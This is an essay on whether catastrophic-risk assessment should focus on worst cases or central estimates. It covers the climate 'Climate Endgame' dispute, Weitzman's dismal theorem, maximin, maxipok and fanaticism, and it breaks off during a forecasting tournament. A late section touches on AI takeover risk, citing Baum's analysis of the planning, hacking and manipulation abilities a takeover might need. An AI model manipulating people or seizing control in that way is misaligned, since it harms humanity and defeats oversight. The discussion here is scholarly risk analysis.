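# Worst cases or central estimates: what catastrophic-risk assessment should focus on

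## Central estimates, worst cases and the dispute over climate assessment

Catastrophic-risk assessment is the study of events that could kill a large share of humanity or wreck the systems people depend on. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and, in much recent work, advanced artificial intelligence. An assessment can focus on a central estimate, which is a single middle figure for what will probably happen, or on the worst case, which is the most harmful outcome the assessors judge plausible. In 2022 a team led by Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that also works on AI, argued that climate science neglects its worst cases, and other climate researchers disputed this in print. Climate is a useful test because it has more data and better models than most catastrophic risks, yet specialists still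 disagreed about whether the extremes got too little attention or too much.

The median, expected value and worst case of the same risk can differ widely. Suppose a risk carries a 99% chance of losing 1 life and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The median loss is 1 life, because at least half of the probability lies at or below that value and at least half at or above it. The expected value is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 lives. The worst case is 1,000 lives. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the risk depending on which one it was.

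Statisticians call the extreme, low-probability end of a range of outcomes its tail. In the gamble, the tail supplies 10 of the 10.99 units of expected loss. If its probability is really 0.1%, the expected loss drops to about 2; if it is 2%, the expected loss rises to about 21. The median and the worst case stay the same. The expected value therefore depends heavily on the tail's probability, which is usually the number assessors know least well. But the median leaves out the size of the disaster, and the worst case leaves out its probability. The difficulty grows when a tail is fat, meaning that probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get more extreme. Each equal step outward in an exponential tail cuts the probability by the same factor, whereas in a fat tail the factor gets smaller, so very extreme outcomes remain likely enough to matter.

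"Focus on the tail" can mean that researchers should study worst cases more, that assessment bodies should report them more prominently, or that worst cases should decide policy. People who argue about it often switch between these meanings. Someone can accept the claim about research and reject the claim about policy, just as an insurer can model a once-in-a-thousand-years flood without pricing every policy as if that flood were expected next year. The claims also need different evidence. A review of the literature can show whether research is lacking, while the value of prominent reporting depends on how governments and the public react to it. The claim about policy depends on which rule should govern decisions, and counting papers cannot settle that.

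### The argument of "Climate Endgame"

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, make all of these claims but focus mostly on the one about research. They start by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which had itself noted how few studies quantify the total global impact of warming of 3 °C or more above preindustrial levels. Yet by the estimate they cite, the emissions path at the time led to between 2.1 and 3.9 °C of warming by 2100.

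Their main evidence for neglect comes from text mining. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider, Kemp and colleagues extracted every figure of the form "X °C" from the IPCC's fifth assessment and its special reports up to 2020. They compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability, using an existing estimate for a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million. (The actual concentration was a little above 410.) Warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for just over 10% of the mentions. For 6 °C or more, the figures were 10% and less than 1%. In a follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), Jehn, Kemp and colleagues found that the first four IPCC assessments had covered temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally, while the fifth and sixth gave much more attention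 to the lower ones.

These counts are rough. When the 2021 team checked the mentions of high temperatures by hand, many had nothing to do with global warming levels; one mention of 8 °C referred to the temperature that suits salmon. The real coverage of high warming was therefore thinner than the count suggests. However, the choice of 700 parts per million makes the mismatch look larger, because the stated policies of the time, if carried out, pointed to about 550. At that concentration, research focus and probability overlap in the team's own comparison if the special report on 1.5 °C, which governments had requested, is left out. The mismatch is therefore large under high emissions and much smaller under stated policies. A count of temperatures also includes every passing reference to a policy target, whether or not it is backed by research on impacts.

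Kemp and his co-authors attribute the neglect partly to the targets in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Governments set the goal of holding warming well below 2 °C and aspired to 1.5 °C, and research then concentrated on those levels of warming. Kemp and his colleagues also blame professional caution. Climate scientists, wary of seeming alarmist, tend to "err on the side of least drama", and the IPCC's consensus procedures can reinforce the habit. It is also harder to study how one crisis sets off another than to study a single hazard.

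Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody knows its exact value, so future warming would be uncertain even if future concentrations were known. Kemp and colleagues describe its distribution as heavy-tailed and, citing the IPCC, give an 18% probability that it exceeds 4.5 °C.

That 18% does not fit the IPCC's own ranges. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* give a best estimate of 3 °C. The panel's "likely" range, which covers at least 66% of the probability, is 2.5 to 4 °C, which leaves about 17% above 4 °C if the remainder splits evenly. Its "very likely" range is 2 to 5 °C. The notes to the IPCC's *Figure 7.18* define "very likely" as the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about 5% lies above 5 °C. The chance of exceeding 4.5 °C must therefore lie between 5% and 17%, and about 10% is a fair reading. The higher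 number probably comes from a review that the Cambridge-led team also used, *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020). It found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C under different assumptions, and a 6 to 18% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. "Climate Endgame" thus seems to present the top of a range as the estimate. This is an awkward slip in a paper about taking care with tails, but its argument survives the correction, because a 10% chance of so sensitive a climate is still alarming.

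The authors expect damage to rise faster than temperature. One study they cite looked at the four top maize-producing regions and found that the yearly likelihood of production losses above 10% was 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. Losses can then spread. For example, a cyclone could destroy power lines just before a deadly heat wave, or a failed harvest could raise food prices and contribute to conflict or a financial crisis. If this is right, even moderate warming could cause a catastrophe in a fragile enough society. This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it. The authors rely on past societies that collapsed or changed under climatic stress, and on an analogy with the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They warn against reading too much into premodern cases, and they put no probability on a global collapse.

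They call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that researchers know neither the full range of outcomes nor their probabilities. For such cases they recommend the minimax criterion, better known as maximin when the outcomes are gains, which picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. Philosophers and economists have long disputed that rule, but the case for more research does not depend on it, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might give a better median outcome than the warming it offsets but a worse tail, because a breakdown of the system would bring rapid warming. An assessor who compared only medians would miss that risk, whatever decision rule the policymaker used.

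Finally, they call for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, noting that none of the panel's fourteen special reports had covered it. They argue that knowledge of worst cases can move people to act, giving the example of "nuclear winter", the 1983 hypothesis that smoke from a nuclear war would darken and chill the planet.

### Counting scenarios, counting catastrophes

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophic climate futures but deny that these have been neglected. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios, where the text miners had counted mentions of temperatures, and got the opposite result. The scenario RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, which describe a century of enormous growth in fossil-fuel use, made up about half of all scenario mentions in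 the impact volumes of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Burgess and his co-authors consider both scenarios implausible, along with the somewhat lower SSP3-7.0, which the Cambridge-led team had used for its maps of future heat. They propose SSP2-4.5 as a plausible high-end scenario. It leads to warming of between 2.1 and 3.5 °C by 2100, with projected economic damage of roughly 2 to 15% of world output. They fear that more attention to implausible catastrophes would crowd out work on more likely futures.

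Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, rightly answer that a count of emissions scenarios does not measure the study of catastrophe. A researcher can run SSP5-8.5 through a crop model and report a fall in yields without considering famine, war or the failure of states, so a literature full of extreme scenarios can still contain little about extreme consequences. But the same objection applies to the temperature counts on which the reply relies. "Climate Endgame" itself offers better evidence. It cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, most of them from 1985 to 2013, which found that only 189, or 9%, had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health impacts or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict. The review is old and covers only one field, but it at least measures attention to extreme consequences. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in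 *Reply to Kelman*, add that disaster managers routinely take unlikely extremes seriously, while climate risk analysts rarely do.

The exchange also included a dispute over arithmetic. In their reply to Burgess, Kemp and his co-authors list five layers of climate risk: emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human reaction. They write that if each layer has a 99% chance of turning out non-catastrophic, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe somewhere in the chain (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke calls this a mathematical mistake and instead multiplies the five 1% chances together, which gives one in ten billion.

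Both figures are calculated correctly, but from assumptions that are not believable. The 5% is correct only if one failed layer is enough for catastrophe, but high emissions alone kill nobody if the climate responds mildly and societies cope. The one in ten billion is correct only if all five layers must fail and do so independently, but a disaster in one layer makes trouble in the next more likely. If each layer's chance of failure stays at 1% while the layers become more closely linked, the first figure falls and the second rises until both reach 1%. Because the 1% is an invented number, the exercise illustrates how much the answer depends on how the layers combine and does not estimate the risk.

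Burgess and his co-authors also worry about how alarm affects politics. They write that frightening, mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilization and abortion programmes in several countries, including China's one-child policy, with up to 100 million coerced abortions. Their other example is Sri Lanka, where a government worried about pollution abruptly banned synthetic fertilizers and pesticides in 2021, which helped cause an agricultural and economic crisis. They also cite an international survey in which 45% of young people said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives.

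Kemp and colleagues reply that soothing misinformation can also produce dangerous policy, and that knowledge of extremes does not lead to dictatorship. They want citizens to deliberate on the findings, and they again cite nuclear winter research, which they say strengthened popular disarmament campaigns. Pielke disputes the example, quoting the historian Lawrence Badash, who concluded that the Reagan administration adopted the idea and presented its arms build-up as the way to prevent such a winter. Both sides rely on single cases, which do not show how often a publicized worst case leads to coercion, panic or sensible precaution. The cases are relevant to how prominently to report extremes and how to act on them, but they are a poor reason to leave extremes unstudied.

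### The end of the highest emissions scenario

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that climate modellers worldwide will run in CMIP7, the latest round of a shared modelling project whose results feed into the IPCC's next assessment. The scenarios no longer include SSP5-8.5, which is at the centre of the dispute. They judged its emissions implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. By "plausible" they mean that something has a non-negligible likelihood. Their new top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon climate policy, international cooperation breaks down and the spread of clean energy slows.

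In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, using 841 versions that span the uncertainty about the climate's response. The new top scenario, High, reaches a median of 3.3 °C in 2100, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C, while SSP5-8.5, which it replaces, reaches 4.7 °C. High also has about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5. The central estimate of the old top scenario is therefore above the 95th percentile of its replacement, at least up to 2100.

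Donald Trump declared that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC responded in May that it neither wrote nor owns the scenarios; researchers produce them under the World Climate Research Programme, and the panel assesses the results. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, published the same month, Hausfather, Peters and Forster accept the change, and two of them had argued in 2020 that RCP8.5 was growing less plausible every year. They write that even when RCP8.5 was new, it was at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, and that many users then mistook it for business as usual. They attribute about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between RCP8.5 and the new current-policies scenario to progress in policy and technology, and the rest to the fact that RCP8.5 was never a likely baseline. They therefore concede a good part of the complaint made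 by Burgess and his co-authors.

The three scientists also insist that high warming can still happen, because emissions are only one source of uncertainty. The climate's sensitivity is also uncertain, as is the carbon cycle, which determines how much of the emitted gas stays in the air. Hausfather's later figures show how much these two uncertainties matter. In the Medium scenario, which assumes policies stay as they were in 2025, median warming in 2100 is 2.9 °C. The chance of reaching 4 °C is about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. In the High scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is about 60%, and warming reaches 5 °C in roughly a fifth of the model runs.

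Both sides of the 2022 dispute can find support in the new scenarios. The critics called the most extreme emissions pathways implausible, and the people who design the scenarios now agree about the highest of them. But Kemp and colleagues had already acknowledged that such emissions looked unlikely. They based their case on a stronger response from the Earth system, emissions that continue for longer and the fragility of societies. The Medium and High results for 2150 support the concern about duration, and the climate's response remains uncertain. The new scenarios provide no evidence for or against the claim about fragility.

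Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the teams who built the scenarios to leave out all effects of climate change on society, including effects on farming and economic growth. This was reasonable because other researchers will use the results to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. As a result, people in the High scenario keep burning fossil fuels through more than 3 °C of warming that has no effect on their economy. The designers say that their judgement of plausibility depends on this assumption, most of all at the high end. Real damage might cut emissions by shrinking the economy, or raise them by destroying the cooperation that climate policy needs.

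The designers also gave the scenarios no probabilities, because they think doing so would take subjective judgements on which researchers do not agree. The 60% chance of passing 4 °C therefore applies only if the world follows High, and nobody on the project has said how likely that is. Without that probability, one cannot calculate the overall chance of passing 4 °C or an expected loss, which was easy to calculate for the gamble. Research on societal collapse would have to supply even more of the missing information. The IPCC does not plan to produce the special report that might have prompted such research, and the only special report planned for its current cycle, due in March 2027, is about cities.

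## When a small chance of catastrophe should decide the choice

Even if researchers put a probability on every scenario, policymakers might not get a usable expected loss, because the expected loss is not finite if the distribution of losses has a fat enough tail. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this can happen even to people who reason correctly from their data, a result he called the dismal theorem.

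Suppose growth in consumption over the next two centuries, after subtracting climate damage, follows a bell curve. If economists knew how wide the curve was, they could ignore the extreme outcomes, because a bell curve has thin tails. But they have to estimate the width from limited data. To account for that uncertainty, they can average over all the widths the data allow, which produces a curve called Student's t-distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but they remain fatter than a bell curve's because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to have observed many.

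The second ingredient is that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. Relative risk aversion measures how much more. A value of 2 means that halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. The bell curve in Weitzman's model describes the logarithm of consumption, so each step into the bad tail divides consumption by a constant factor. The worth of an extra unit therefore rises exponentially with the number of steps, while the probability falls only as a power of that number. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected worth of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite as long as relative risk aversion stays above zero.

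Weitzman avoided concluding that anyone should pay an infinite price by putting a floor under consumption, based on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. If a statistical life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption and risk aversion is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If a life is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, which might be more accurate when a whole civilization is at stake, the floor is 0.1%. As the assumed value of a life rises, the floor drops and the worth of protection grows without limit, so the amount worth paying depends on a number that nobody knows how to set.

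### Nordhaus's simplified version

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reduced the problem to two numbers. The first is relative risk aversion, a, which is assumed to be above 1. The utility of consuming c is c^(1−a)/(1−a), which falls to minus infinity as c approaches zero. The second number, k, describes the tail of the probability distribution. Near zero consumption, the probability density behaves like c^k, so a smaller k makes ruinous outcomes more likely. Multiplying density by utility gives each level of consumption a contribution to expected utility proportional to c^(1−a+k). The sum of these contributions down to zero consumption is finite only if k + 2 − a is above 0.

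Two cases show the difference. Each total leaves out the constants and the minus sign and adds up the contributions between a low cutoff and c = 1. With a = 2 and k = 1.5, the total is about 0.67 whether the cutoff is 0.01 or 0.0001. With a = 3.5 and k = 1, the total is 18 at a cutoff of 0.01, 198 at 0.0001 and 1,998 at 0.000001, and it grows without limit as the cutoff approaches zero. In this version, then, a fat tail is not enough to make the total infinite. The tail must be fat relative to how much people dread poverty, which is why Nordhaus describes the theorem as requiring strong risk aversion. Weitzman's original version requires less risk aversion because its fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total ruin far more likely.

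Nordhaus uses building codes near an earthquake fault to show what this means for a decision. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance, and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the analysis with a cutoff of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it grows but levels off, the tail matters, but the planners can still find a best distance. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. In strong tail dominance, which is the case the dismal theorem describes, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and there is no best policy.

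Nordhaus doubts that a small chance of catastrophe should decide climate policy. He objects to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad, because it implies that a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and he thinks it more realistic to treat the loss as enormous but finite. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies, so an infinite expected loss is no help in choosing between the available options if none of them can change the worst outcomes.

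Nordhaus's third objection is empirical. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per head fell by more than 50% over a ten-year period in about 1% of observations. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for these falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure for the exponent, he concluded that the worth of an extra unit of consumption would become infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is more than people normally show.

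That threshold seems to be one too high. The estimated exponent describes the share of disasters worse than a given size, whereas k describes the density, which is one power lower. An exponent of 3 therefore means k = 2, so the worth of an extra unit becomes infinite at a risk aversion of 3, and expected utility itself does so at 4. For the worst disasters the threshold is about 2.4, uncomfortably close to the value of 2 that Weitzman uses. The data also come from single countries that could still trade and receive aid, so they are weak evidence about a global collapse.

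### Weitzman's reply and Millner's verdict

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called infinity "a side show". Anyone can remove it by capping the losses or cutting off the tail, but the finite answer then depends heavily on where they put the cap or the cut. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve for climate sensitivity, both set to give a 50% chance of exceeding 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The chance of sensitivity above 10 °C is 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve and 0.00007% on the thin-tailed one. That is a 20,000-fold difference, and evidence on moderate warming is not enough to choose between the curves. The 15% is somewhat higher than the IPCC's current ranges suggest, but a lower figure would leave the same problem.

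The assumed damage matters just as much. Weitzman took the damage formula from Nordhaus's climate-economy model, DICE, and extended it to 10 °C of warming, a use Nordhaus never intended. The formula gave a loss of only 19% of world output, which, spread over two centuries, is like slowing annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. With such a formula, extreme warming can hardly affect the result, whatever its probability.

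Weitzman compares the choice to fire insurance. If one adviser says a house needs full cover and an equally credible one says it needs none, the owner should not flip a coin, because an uninsured fire would cost far more than an unnecessary premium. This is a good argument for leaning towards caution, but it does not establish how much to pay. Weitzman's own rough estimate, which he admits has serious flaws, was about ten years' income per person to avoid a 1-in-20 chance of the "death of humanity".

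In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Antony Millner (2013) reviews the objections and finds only the one about utility convincing. Other economists had developed the objection about missing policies by arguing that, if people can set aside consumption for the future with certainty, the first unit may be infinitely valuable, but the next is not because a minimum is already guaranteed. The best amount to save is therefore finite. Millner replies that cutting emissions does not guarantee a minimum, because a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. His extended model uses the damage exponent from DICE and a tail in which the probability density of warming falls as the inverse square of temperature. In that model, the expected loss is finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5, a modest value that is lower than Weitzman's 2.

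Millner also rejects the argument that the problem disappears because physics limits warming at any given date. Consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. The usual damage formulas rule this out only by implying that people would still consume something at average temperatures above the boiling point of blood.

The objection about utility holds up. A small change to the formula limits how bad zero consumption can be, which removes the infinity. Millner cites a theorem that, with such a limit, events of sufficiently small probability cannot change which policy ranks higher, and he concludes that the dismal theorem then has no bearing on the choice between policies. That conclusion goes too far, because how small is "sufficiently small" depends on the limit. If the loss from a catastrophe can be at most a million times the gain from a policy, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe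 can still cancel the gain. Nordhaus is therefore right that the infinity comes from the choice of utility function, but the analyst still has to choose the limit, as Weitzman argues, and that choice can decide which policy ranks higher.

More data would not settle that number, because setting it requires deciding whether the value of a civilization is just the sum of the lives in it, as David Frank (2017) notes in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*. Conte and Kelly (2021) find in their survey, *Understanding the Improbable*, that nobody has established whether future consumption has a fat tail, since there is little or no evidence on how economies perform after 7 °C of warming. Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that Weitzman and Nordhaus hardly disagree about the evidence. Both accept that the probability of a civilization-ending outcome is low and unknown, but Weitzman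 takes this as a reason to include such outcomes in the model, while Nordhaus, at least in 2007, took it as a reason to leave them out.

Even without a fat tail, large spending on prevention can be justified. *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury (2026), describes Charles Jones's 2025 calculation of how much society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. Jones combined the ordinary value of a statistical life with a modest probability of catastrophe and gave no weight to future generations. His model justified spending 1% of GDP a year in some versions and more than 8% in the baseline. All the quantities are finite, so the argument is about whether the inputs are right.

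### Rules that need fewer probabilities

If probability estimates are too unreliable to calculate an expected value, one could use a rule that doesn't need them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes one for risks of ruin, meaning the total failure of a system. Under this rule, if an action is suspected of risking severe global harm to public health or the environment, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and those who want to take it must prove that. Ordinary analysis is enough for local and recoverable harms. Ruin needs a separate rule because people cannot average it out over many attempts. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding it.

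The restriction makes the rule far more usable than a general call for precaution, but the rule does not help when every option carries a suspected risk of ruin. Spraying particles into the stratosphere is such a case, because neither going ahead nor holding back is nearly certain to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to the precautionary principle in general in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a Cato Institute article. He argued that the principle, taken seriously, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

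Sunstein is more favorable to maximin, but only in special conditions. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive when, for example, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, he considers cases where no probabilities are available and draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when three conditions all held: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. He imagines a choice between two options: one brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people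 would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of the bullet.

If safety costs little, almost any sensible rule recommends it and maximin adds nothing, but if safety is expensive, Rawls's condition about gains fails. Sunstein argues that safety is usually expensive. Eliminating the worst cases of climate change would raise energy prices and probably poverty, and eliminating those of AI would mean losing large gains in health and income. Gardiner answers that the cost of stabilizing emissions is manageable compared with the possible damage. If so, the minimax recommendation in "Climate Endgame" is reasonable, but mainly because of how the costs compare with the damage. Sunstein also notes that Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops, which Taleb and his co-authors also use, now looks badly out of date.

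Regulators can sometimes decide by comparing only the ranges of possible costs and benefits. In one of Sunstein's examples, a technology costs $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method stops working when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap, as they do for most disputed catastrophes.

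The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different rule, maxipok, which he set out again in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, but the two can lead to opposite choices. No policy can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so extinction is the worst case of every option. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whatever would be best if extinction were coming anyway (Bostrom's example is partying), whereas under maxipok they should make extinction less likely.

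Applying maxipok requires estimating, or at least ranking, the probabilities of an OK outcome, but not judging how good the OK outcomes are. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving into a future worth 50 on some scale. Raising the chance to 91% adds 0.5 to the expected value, while raising the quality of the future from 50 to 60 adds 9. Maxipok still favours the first. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the rule works only if most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If many lie in between, people could do a great deal of good by influencing which values and institutions become permanent. Defenders can reply that the permanent triumph of terrible institutions already counts as an existential catastrophe, but this doesn't cover mediocre futures, where the objection is strongest. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a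 rule of thumb, and its usefulness also depends on the size of the risk. Toby Ord puts the risk at one in six this century, while David Thorstad thinks it is much exaggerated.

### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Bostrom uses expected value to argue that reducing existential risk should take priority. If the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. By this calculation, a reduction too small for anyone to detect is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. It holds that however good a sure thing is, and however small a probability, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better.

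This strikes most people as absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, with 99.9% of the previous chance of paying out. Each such swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer. To prevent this, they must at some point turn down a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. They show that the only other way to avoid preferring the last ticket to the first is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

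A limit on utility, the remedy for the dismal theorem, is timid in this way. Once losses are near the limit, making the catastrophe a thousand times larger barely changes the calculation. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) raises another difficulty. With a limit on total value, the right choice can depend on how much good or bad there is in places and times the choice cannot affect, such as ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism, though odd, may be the less bad option.

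Bradley Monton disagrees in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people may ignore probabilities below some threshold. Suppose, though, that the threshold is one in a million and there are ten million independent hazards, each with a chance of one in two million. Someone who checks them one at a time ignores them all, although the chance that at least one strikes is over 99%. Grouping the hazards solves this, but then the answer depends on how they are grouped. The threshold is also hard to justify. Monton's is about one in two quadrillion, while the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, which is one in 100 million, lies between the two.

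Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) keeps small probabilities in the calculation but lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. If a gamble has a good outcome worth g with probability p, and otherwise a bad outcome worth b, its expected value is b + p(g − b). Buchak replaces p with a function r(p), which for a cautious person might be p². If survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, a 1% chance of extinction lowers the expected value by 1, but lowers this cautious person's measure by almost 2. This kind of caution seems to strengthen the case for preventing catastrophe.

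Richard Pettigrew has shown that risk aversion can instead favour extinction. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024), he accepts the ethics behind the usual case for protecting the long-term future and changes only the attitude to risk. Humanity might survive into a long future full of misery, which would be worse than extinction, and a risk-averse decision-maker gives that possibility extra weight. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a long happy future 100 and a long miserable one −100, and survival has a 70% chance of leading to the happy one. The expected value of surviving is 40. With the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², the 70% chance counts as 0.49, and the value of surviving is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction.

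These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. With this weighting, extinction ranks above survival only if the probability of the miserable future is above about 29%, and the 0 for extinction leaves out the suffering and death it would involve. One can also reject the premise that misery in some lives can be added up and weighed against happiness in others. But someone who accepts the premise cannot assume that being more risk-averse means putting more effort into preventing extinction. They first need to estimate how likely a surviving humanity is to be miserable.

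## Whether AI catastrophe is a small-probability event

Most of these decision rules need at least a rough probability, and published estimates for AI catastrophe range from below 1% to above 25%. "Climate Endgame" does not help here because it applies its argument only to climate change. Other researchers at CSER and elsewhere have made similar arguments about AI, though usually only one step at a time.

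Avin, Sundaram and colleagues argued in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a CSER submission to a UK parliamentary committee, that government risk assessments must be able to handle existential risks, which have no precedent in human history and require a response before the loss is irreversible. The submission lists AI among the technologies that could drive these risks, but it does not claim that worst cases should outweigh central estimates. Price (2023), a former academic director of CSER, criticized *Nature* for an editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thought the journal had not met the responsibility that came with its influence on science policy.

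The closest parallel to the climate argument is in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Baum (2024) argues that an extreme risk can deserve analysis even when experts agree that it is minimal, because the experts may be wrong. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about 0.05%, or 500 times the original figure. Doubt changes a high estimate much less. Someone who sees a 50% chance that an argument for a 10% risk is worthless would still put the risk at 5% or more.

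Baum uses this to justify research rather than drastic policy. He compared the language models of the time with the abilities an AI might need to take over the world, such as long-range planning, hacking and manipulating people. The models fell far short, so he saw no case for a global moratorium enforced by air strikes, which could raise the risk of nuclear war. His evidence on capabilities is now badly out of date, since much of it concerns GPT-4's failures at simple planning. But he made his conclusion conditional, saying that governments should watch for warning signs and act more forcefully if they appear.

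Luke Kemp, who led "Climate Endgame", has not gone so far as to endorse the expected-value argument for putting extinction first. Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize the field's reliance on expected value under uncertainty as hard to justify and inconsistent with good practice in disaster management and climate science.

How much the choice between worst cases and central estimates matters depends on the probability of catastrophe. With a population of 8 billion, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives, before counting anyone not yet born. That is enough to warrant serious concern without a special rule for unlikely outcomes. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 8 million lives, or roughly 100,000 a year if spread over the rest of the century, which is less than a tenth of annual road deaths worldwide. That would still justify some spending, but the case for very costly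 measures would depend on how much extra weight the decision rule gives to extinction.

### Ord's estimate and the persuasion tournament

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with goals opposed to humanity's causes an existential catastrophe within a century. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Ord later explained the figure as a 50% chance that AI surpasses humans this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future. It was a personal judgement, and he warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. He gave climate change only a 1 in 1,000 chance, so on his numbers the argument about tails matters a good deal for climate but hardly at all for AI.

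Two years later, a group of forecasting researchers tested whether people who disagreed about such numbers could persuade one another. They recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with teammates from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before making their last forecasts. The organizers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Because they could not pay prizes after an extinction, they rewarded participants on distant questions for predicting what the others would say.

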